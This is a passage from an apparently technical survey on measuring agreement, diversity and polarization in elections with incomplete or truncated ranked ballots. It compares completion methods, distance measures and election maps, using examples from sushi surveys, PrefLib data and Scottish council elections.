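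Aledo, Molina and Gámez (2019), in *Using extension sets to aggregate partial rankings in a flexible setting*, use this idea to find a consensus. They replace each incomplete ballot with its extension set, the set of its completions, so that methods for complete rankings, such as Kemeny's and Borda's, can be applied. The simplest version splits each vote equally among its completions. A Kemeny ranking of the split votes then minimizes the sum, over all ballots, of the average distance to each ballot's completions.

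Equal splitting suits some surveys. If a researcher draws ten of 100 types of sushi uniformly at random, a further type drawn at random is equally likely to fall into each of the eleven gaps in the respondent's order, so it ranks above her favourite of the ten with probability 1/11. The actual sushi survey favoured types that appear on more menus, so the types a respondent did not see tend to be rarer, and the calculation is off if people like rare types less. It is also wrong for any particular type that most people are known to love or hate.

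Other people's answers can indicate which completions are more likely. *Learning Mallows Models with Pairwise Preferences* weights the completions by a Mallows model, with several centres if the population has several groups. A completion at distance d from the centre gets a weight proportional to φᵈ, where φ measures how widely the rankings scatter around the centre. If φ = 1, all completions get equal weight.

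Suppose the centre is ABCDE and φ = 1/2. The voter who listed A, B, C then prefers D to E with probability 2/3 instead of 1/2, and the voter who listed A, E probably ranks B, C and D in roughly that order. The average distance between the two ballots falls from 4 to about 3.6. As φ approaches 0, the average approaches 3, because both voters then almost certainly rank their unlisted candidates in the same order as the centre.

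The paper's method builds each completion by inserting the options one at a time, in the order of the centre, into positions the ballot allows. The probability of a position is multiplied by φ for each option that the new one is placed ahead of. This gives the exact probabilities for truncated ballots and an approximation for other partial orders, which was close in tests with up to 20 options. To estimate the centres from the data, the program starts with a guess, then repeatedly draws completions and recomputes the centres from the completed ballots.

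The paper's simulations and its test on the complete sushi rankings hid comparisons at random, so whether a comparison was missing never depended on the preference itself. Real ballots may violate this assumption. The order of unlisted candidates on an Irish ballot is not missing at random, because voters leave out the candidates they like least. Recording that listed candidates beat unlisted ones corrects much of this, as long as a voter's decision to stop is unrelated to how they would order the rest. But voters may stop because they see no difference among the rest, and the model would then replace their indifference with the general opinion of other voters. The model would also make a group look more united than it is if the voters who leave candidates unranked hold unusual views.

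*Distances Between Partial Preference Orderings* (Dezert, Shekhovtsov and Sałabun, 2024) avoids choosing a probability for each completion. It begins by comparing every completion of one ballot with every completion of the other, but this soon becomes impossible. A ballot that ranks ten of 100 types of sushi has about 10¹⁵¹ completions. The paper's alternative is to describe the missing information with belief functions, which can assign weight to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. For a pair nobody asked about, all the weight can go to "A above B, B above A or a tie", whereas a probability model would need a probability for each of the three. Belief functions describe ignorance more accurately, but they don't help when the omission itself is informative, as when a voter chose whom to leave out.

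Dezert and colleagues also replace the Kemeny distance with the Frobenius distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between the two sign matrices. For strict rankings, the normalized version is the square root of the normalized Kemeny distance, so BAC and BCA are 0.58 apart instead of 1/3. They say it meets all of Kemeny's conditions, which would contradict his uniqueness theorem, but it fails betweenness. ACB lies between ABC and CAB, so its distances to those two rankings should add up to the distance between them. Before normalization, ACB is √8 from each, which adds up to about 5.7, but ABC and CAB are only 4 apart. Their treatment of missing comparisons therefore does not extend the Kemeny distance, although belief functions could presumably be combined with that distance.

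## Measuring agreement, diversity and polarization when ballots are incomplete

Suppose half the voters in an election hold the ranking ABCD and the other half hold DCBA. If everyone writes down the whole ranking, the polarization index is 1 and the agreement index is 0. If the ballot has room for only one name, half the voters write A and half write D. The voters' preferences are the same, but the indices change by an amount that depends on the distance used to compare the ballots.

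If unranked options are treated as tied for last, an A ballot and a D ballot reverse one pair, A and D. Four more pairs are ordered on only one of the ballots, and both ballots tie B with C. The distance is 1 + 4/2 = 3, compared with 6 between the full rankings. With one centre, half the voters are at distance 3 and the mean distance is 1.5. With two centres the mean is 0, so polarization is 2 · (1.5 − 0)/6 = 0.5. Under projection, the ballots share no pair of options, so every distance is 0 and the measure cannot separate the two camps. Averaging over completions puts two A ballots 1.5 apart and an A ballot 3.5 from a D ballot. The mean distance is then 2.5 with one centre and 1.5 with two, and polarization is 2 · (2.5 − 1.5)/6 = 1/3.

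| What voters write, and how the analyst reads it | Agreement | Diversity | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rankings | 0 | 0.20 | 1 |
| First choice, unlisted tied last | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| First choice, average over completions | 0.33 | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| First choice, projection | undefined | 0 | 0 |

These figures use the newer diversity index, with five k-Kemeny distances and centres taken from the votes cast. If the centres must instead be complete rankings, polarization on the tied-last reading is only 1/6, because even the best centre must break the ties on every ballot.

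Truncation can also make a group look more divided than it is. Suppose half the voters rank the candidates ABCD and half rank them BACD. They disagree on one pair out of six, so polarization is 1/6 and agreement is 5/6. If they list only their first choices, half write A and half write B. Apart from the candidates' names, these are the same ballots as in the previous example, so if unlisted candidates are treated as tied for last, polarization rises to 1/2 and agreement falls to 1/2. Any index that treats candidates equally and depends only on the ballots must give both electorates the same score, although one is completely polarized and the other disagrees on only one pair.

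### Indices for truncated ballots

Faliszewski and colleagues, in their paper on elections of different sizes, use the tied-last reading and adjust the agreement index to fit it. Agreement on a pair of candidates x and y is either the share of voters who tie them or the gap between the share who prefer x and the share who prefer y, whichever is larger. The index is the average over all pairs. In the example, agreement is 0 on A and D, 1 on B and C (which every voter ties), and 0.5 on each of the other four pairs.

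Because of the second number, identical ballots always score 1. With four candidates, if every voter listed only A, the gaps alone would give an agreement of 0.5, because nobody orders the three pairs among B, C and D. But the same rule also counts voters as agreeing on a pair when they express no preference on it. Suppose there are 60 candidates and 60 voters, and each voter lists only one candidate, all different. On any pair, 58 of the 60 voters express no preference, so the agreement index is 0.97.

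The same problem arises on approval ballots. Faliszewski and colleagues examine an index that compares how many voters approve and disapprove of each candidate, and it too gives 0.97 when 60 voters each approve a different one of 60 candidates. They accept that counting shared disapproval as agreement may be reasonable in a parliament, but not when residents vote on which local projects to fund. One of their alternatives adds up the distances from the votes to the yes-or-no ballot closest to them all, and compares this total with nearly the largest possible for ballots of that average length. It gives the 60 voters an agreement of 0. The indices for truncated rankings have no such correction for ballot length.

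Ballot length limits the values these indices can take. Agreement on a pair is never less than the share of voters who tie it, so the agreement index can't fall below the average share of pairs that voters leave unordered.

The triangle inequality sets an upper bound on polarization. Let u and w be the best two centres. Moving a voter from w to u increases her distance from her centre by at most d(u, w). The smaller of the two groups contains at most half the voters, so moving that group to the other centre adds at most d(u, w)/2 per voter, averaged over all voters. The polarization index is therefore at most d(u, w) divided by the number of pairs. A pair adds at most 1 to d(u, w) if both centre ballots order it, at most 1/2 if only one does, and nothing if neither does. So the index can't exceed the average share of pairs that the two centre ballots order.

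| Every voter lists | Lowest possible agreement | Highest possible polarization |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 candidates | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 of 16 | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| 3 of 14 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1 of 14 | 0.86 | 0.14 |
| 10 of 100 | 0.81 | 0.19 |

Two equal camps with opposite rankings reach both limits exactly, whatever the number of names on the ballot.

The last row describes the larger sushi survey, in which each respondent ranked ten types out of 100. Faliszewski and colleagues report an agreement index of 0.81 for it, the lowest value possible for ballots of that length. The same 5,000 people have an index of 0.32 on the ten types they all ranked. Nearly all of the apparent agreement in the larger survey comes from the 90 types each person did not rank, which were chosen at random.

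### Distances between whole elections

The three indices can also be used to compare elections of different sizes. Faliszewski and colleagues treat diversity, agreement and polarization as coordinates and call the Euclidean distance between the resulting points the DAP distance. Every identity election lies at (0, 1, 0) and every antagonism election at (0.2, 0, 1), however many candidates there are, so the two are always 1.43 apart.

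When two opposed camps of equal size all rank only their top few candidates, and every voter ranks the same number, the election moves along the straight line from antagonism to identity. With four candidates and one name per ballot, it is exactly halfway between the two.

An alternative measure, the positionwise distance, does not depend on who cast which ballot. For each candidate, it records the share of voters who ranked that candidate first, second, third and so on. It then matches the candidates of one election with those of the other and measures how much of these shares must move, and how far, to make them the same in both elections. If the elections have different numbers of candidates, it duplicates the candidates of each until the numbers are equal. If a ballot is truncated, the measure spreads each unlisted candidate evenly over the remaining places.

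DAP therefore treats unlisted candidates as tied, while the positionwise distance treats every order of them as equally likely. The two distances differ most when every ballot is empty. DAP then places the election at identity, because all the voters tie all the candidates, while the positionwise distance places it at uniformity, because every candidate is equally likely to be in any position.

Neither measure extends the Kemeny-based distance between elections. As explained earlier, no extension of that distance can put all elections of the same type at distance 0 from each other, because antagonism and uniformity are 4/9 apart with three candidates and 11/18 apart with four.

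Each of the two fractions is the share of the disagreement in a uniformity election that remains after the best split around two opposite rankings, so it equals 1 minus the polarization that such a split gives. With three candidates this is 1 − 5/9. The impossibility therefore has the same source as the problem of scale in the polarization index, which is that random votes look less polarized as candidates are added. The identity election causes no conflict, since its distance from both of the other elections is 1 at every size.

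The conflict is wider for the positionwise distance, because the distance between identity and uniformity also grows with the number of candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues' version keeps all uniformity elections together, but does not do so for identity or antagonism elections. DAP keeps all identity elections together and all antagonism elections together, but not all uniformity elections, although large ones end up close to each other.

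DAP was also less sensitive than the positionwise distance to changes in the number of candidates. Faliszewski and colleagues generated pairs of elections from the same model, one with 16 candidates and the other with 8 to 24. The pairs were closer together under DAP, as a share of the largest distance in the data. Even when one election had 16 candidates and the other had 100, elections with random votes were only about 10% of that largest distance apart under DAP.

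### Cutting complete ballots short

Faliszewski and colleagues took 25 complete elections from each of several models, each with 16 candidates and 192 voters. They truncated every ballot to the same length and measured the distance between the original and truncated elections as a share of the largest distance in their data. When voters ranked at least half the candidates, the positionwise distance was under 20% for every model and under 10% for most. The DAP distance was under 5% for most models, but up to 15% for random votes and up to 30% for antagonism.

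For antagonism, ballots that rank 8 of 16 candidates leave 28 of the 120 pairs tied, which moves the election 28/120, or 23%, of the way to identity. DAP thus handles truncation well for groups with moderate scores but worst for the most polarized group, the one a polarization index should detect.

Two further experiments shortened the ballots in other ways. In the first, each voter stopped at a random point in her ranking, and the results were much like those above, with somewhat larger distances. In the second, each candidate dropped out of each vote independently with probability one half, as in the simulated races, and elections from all the models ended up in one dense cluster under both distances. Elections with fairly similar votes moved by about half the largest distance.

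The models become indistinguishable because every pair of candidates contributes the same amount to the agreement index. Suppose a voter ranks x above y. She still does if x stays on her ballot, which has probability 1/2. She ranks y above x if only y stays, and ties them if both drop out, each with probability 1/4. The gap between the shares of voters on the two sides therefore shrinks to a quarter of its original size, so it can't exceed 1/4. Since 1/4 of the voters tie the pair, the larger of the gap and the tied share is 1/4 for every pair. Apart from sampling noise, the agreement index is 0.25 for every election, including identity and antagonism elections.

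This failure comes from treating options that are missing by accident as if the voter had ranked them last. The voters who still rank both x and y are split between them in the original proportions, so an agreement index computed from those voters alone would still be 1 for identity and 0 for antagonism. Ignoring the missing options is clearly the better method when the gaps are accidental, but when voters cut their ballots short themselves, it would discard their preference for the listed candidates over the unlisted ones.

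### The map of PrefLib

Faliszewski and colleagues used DAP to draw a map of the elections in PrefLib, with the ballots as the voters cast them. They took at most ten files from each dataset so that large datasets wouldn't dominate. The elections have from 3 to about 2,600 candidates and from 4 to about 64,000 voters.

Most of the elections lie in the same region as three kinds of simulated election:

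- Euclidean elections in 2 to 10 dimensions.
- Mallows elections, with a scatter between 0.2 and 0.7 on a scale where 0 means identical votes and 1 means random ones.
- Urn elections in which early votes tend to repeat moderately often.

Political elections and surveys fall in much the same area. Sports data are separate from them and lie near identity, where all voters give the same ranking. Figure skating is the closest to identity because the judges watch the same performances. One region contains many real elections but none generated by the models.

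An election's position depends on how the map treats unranked candidates. On a positionwise map of part of the data, many political elections lie much closer to uniformity than on the DAP map. These include elections in New South Wales and Glasgow, where voters often rank only a few candidates. On the DAP map, these short ballots move the elections towards identity.

The map is almost empty near antagonism. The elections that come closest are a set of web searches with only four votes each, some film rankings from Netflix, and some votes for president of the American Psychological Association, where there is tension between academics and clinicians. Faliszewski and colleagues conclude that PrefLib elections are not strongly polarized.

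In principle, truncation itself could have emptied that region. Suppose there are 12 candidates and two equal camps with exactly opposite rankings. In each camp, half the voters rank everyone and half list only their favourite. Voters still order 58% of the pairs on average, but truncation lowers the polarization index from 1 to 0.29 and raises the agreement index from 0 to 0.42. This happens partly because short ballots make good centres. In this election, a ballot that lists one name is at most 38.5 from any other, while the two full rankings are 66 apart.

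The Irish ballots from Dublin North, also with 12 candidates, have an agreement of 0.41, similar to the example's, and a polarization of 0.16. Their diversity index is 0.42, compared with 0.19 in the example. If the voters formed two united camps, little disagreement would remain after splitting them into those camps, even with many short ballots. The higher diversity therefore makes hidden antagonism in Dublin North unlikely, but doesn't rule it out, because voters who stop ranking at many different points would also raise the diversity somewhat.

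Truncation can't affect complete rankings, so they provide a cleaner test. Six surveys in which 42 people ranked 15 breakfast items have polarization values between 0.05 and 0.24. Eight online tasks, each with about 800 people ranking four puzzles or dot patterns, have values between 0.15 and 0.26. These are low, since a uniformity election with four candidates scores at least 0.39. The highest value among these complete files is 0.40, for 12 rankings of 216 cities. So the gap exists without truncation, but we wouldn't expect people to form opposing camps over breakfast or dot patterns.

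An earlier paper, *Putting a Compass on the Map of Elections* (Boehmer, Bredereck and colleagues, 2021), used the positionwise distance to map elections with 10 candidates and 100 complete votes. All the political elections fell in one quarter of the map, away from antagonism. This doesn't settle the question, because researchers had to fill in the missing parts of real ballots, drop the weakest candidates and draw a sample of votes before mapping them. Completing one voter's ballot from other voters' preferences could hide a camp of voters as easily as ties do.

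*Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) found the same pattern in Formula 1, the Tour de France, music charts and university rankings. These rankings lie about equally far from identity and uniformity. They are clearly closer to "stratification", where everyone puts the same half of the candidates on top, than to antagonism, and again there is little reason to expect two camps in such data.

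The empty region near antagonism is therefore probably real for surveys and sport, but for political elections it is unclear how much of it is due to short ballots.

### Camps in Scottish local elections

Duchin and Tapp look for the camps within an electorate instead of scoring the electorate as a whole. They apply the tied-last distance and its position-based counterpart to 1,070 Scottish council elections held between 2007 and 2022. The elections have 3 to 14 candidates each, and most fill three or four seats.

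Their detailed example is the 2017 election in Pentland Hills, a ward of Edinburgh with seven candidates. The 11,315 voters listed 3.2 names on average, and 1,431 of them ranked all seven. The most common ballot, from 1,342 voters, listed only the two Conservatives, in alphabetical order. With two clusters, this ballot is one of the centres under every method they tried. The other centre always begins with the two candidates of the Scottish National Party (SNP), and in one version continues with the Green. The distance between that version and the Conservative ballot is 13, out of a possible 21. With three clusters, a ballot for the Liberal Democrat and Labour candidates becomes the third centre.

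Projection would erase the ward's clearest division, because the Conservative ballot shares no candidate with an SNP ballot.

The two distances usually agree. They give the same most central ballot in 74.6% of all the elections and the same best pair of centres in 73.5%. Duchin and Tapp also prove that the grouping must be the same if the camps are tight enough and far enough apart. For equal camps and summed distances, their theorem requires the centres to be more than 26 times as far apart as any voter is from her centre. With seven candidates, no two ballots are more than 21 apart, so the camps would have to be nearly unanimous. Camps in real wards are not, so the observed agreement is stronger evidence than the theorem is that the choice between these two distances matters little.

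The methods ignore party labels, so the labels provide an independent check on the results. In 855 of the elections, at least two candidates came from the same major party. One method for sorting candidates into two groups separated members of the same party in only eight of these elections, and another did so in only three. The SNP and the Greens were the two parties most consistently close to each other.

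The check supports the groups of candidates, but it doesn't show that the voters are polarized, because a clustering method set to find two groups of voters always returns two. In Pentland Hills, two clusters scored higher than three on a standard test of how well clusters fit the data, but three also scored well and more closely matched the parties of the voters' first choices.

### Finding divisive options with few questions

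An organizer may want to know which option divides people, rather than how divided they are overall. *Measuring and Controlling Divisiveness in Rank Aggregation* (Colley, Grandi and colleagues, 2023) studies a measure of this. To score option a, the measure splits the voters, for each other option b, into those who prefer a to b and those who prefer b to a. It then finds the average share of other options that a beats in each group and takes the difference. The divisiveness of a is the average of these differences over every b.

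In the electorate of ABCD and DCBA voters, A and D have a divisiveness of 1, because each is first for one group and last for the other. B and C have 1/3. In a uniformity election, the voters who prefer a to b also prefer a to any third option two times out of three, while the other voters do so one time out of three. With m options, every option has a divisiveness of (m + 1)/(3(m − 1)), which is 5/9 with four options. (Colley and colleagues give 1/(m − 1), which leaves out the comparisons with third options.) So unlike the agreement index, this measure distinguishes two camps from random votes. If the ABCD and DCBA voters list only their first choices, B and C drop to 0, since no ballot puts either of them above anything.

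The basic version ignores the sizes of the two groups, so one dissenter who ranks the general favourite last can make it the most divisive option. Colley and colleagues therefore add a parameter that gives more weight to even splits. In their ten-voter example, this changes the most divisive options from the two on which a single voter contradicts everyone else to two others on which the voters divide equally.

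The order of options by divisiveness can change substantially when even a small share of comparisons is missing. In simulations with 100 voters, Colley and colleagues deleted comparisons at random and checked whether the options kept their order from most to least divisive. With more than ten options, deleting 10 to 20% of the comparisons pushed the correlation with the original order below 0.5. The simulated votes were only mildly correlated, so many options were probably almost equally divisive and small errors could reorder them. Real voters also don't skip comparisons at random. Even so, the result is reason for caution about ranking many options by divisiveness when ballots are short.

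Shorter questions avoid the problem only if they cover at least three options at a time. If a survey asks each person only "A or B?", "C or D?" and so on, the ABCD and DCBA voters split evenly on every pair, just as random voters would. If it instead asks people for their favourite among A, B and C, half say A, half say C and nobody says B, whereas random voters would split into thirds.

Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026) build on this observation in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*. For every set of options, they record the share of voters who rank each member first within that set, and they classify measures by how large the sets must be to compute them. Pairs are enough for the agreement index, while divisiveness and the variance of an option's position require sets of three. They also prove that, for any size k, two populations can have the same shares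 on all sets of up to k options but different shares on some set of k + 1.

If voters' preferences are single-peaked and the researcher knows the order of the options along the line, pairwise comparisons are enough to work out the rest. They are also enough under the Plackett–Luce model, in which each option has a fixed strength and voters fill their rankings from the top by drawing options with probability proportional to strength. Either assumption partly determines in advance whether the researcher will find two opposite camps, because single-peaked voters can form them but Plackett–Luce voters cannot.

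Ouaguenouni and colleagues also calculate how many people a survey needs. Finding someone's favourite of three options takes at least two questions. She compares two of the options, then compares the winner with the third. With ten options there are 120 sets of three. To estimate every share to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence, their formula requires 1,915 answers for each set, or about 230,000 people who answer two questions each. Someone who ranks five options needs up to seven comparisons, but her ranking gives her favourite in ten sets of three, so about 23,000 such people would be enough.

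These numbers assume that voters answer honestly and make no mistakes. The method also doesn't cover the polarization and diversity indices based on k-Kemeny distances, which depend on each voter's ranking as a whole. Ouaguenouni and colleagues leave truncated ballots and other partial orders to future work.
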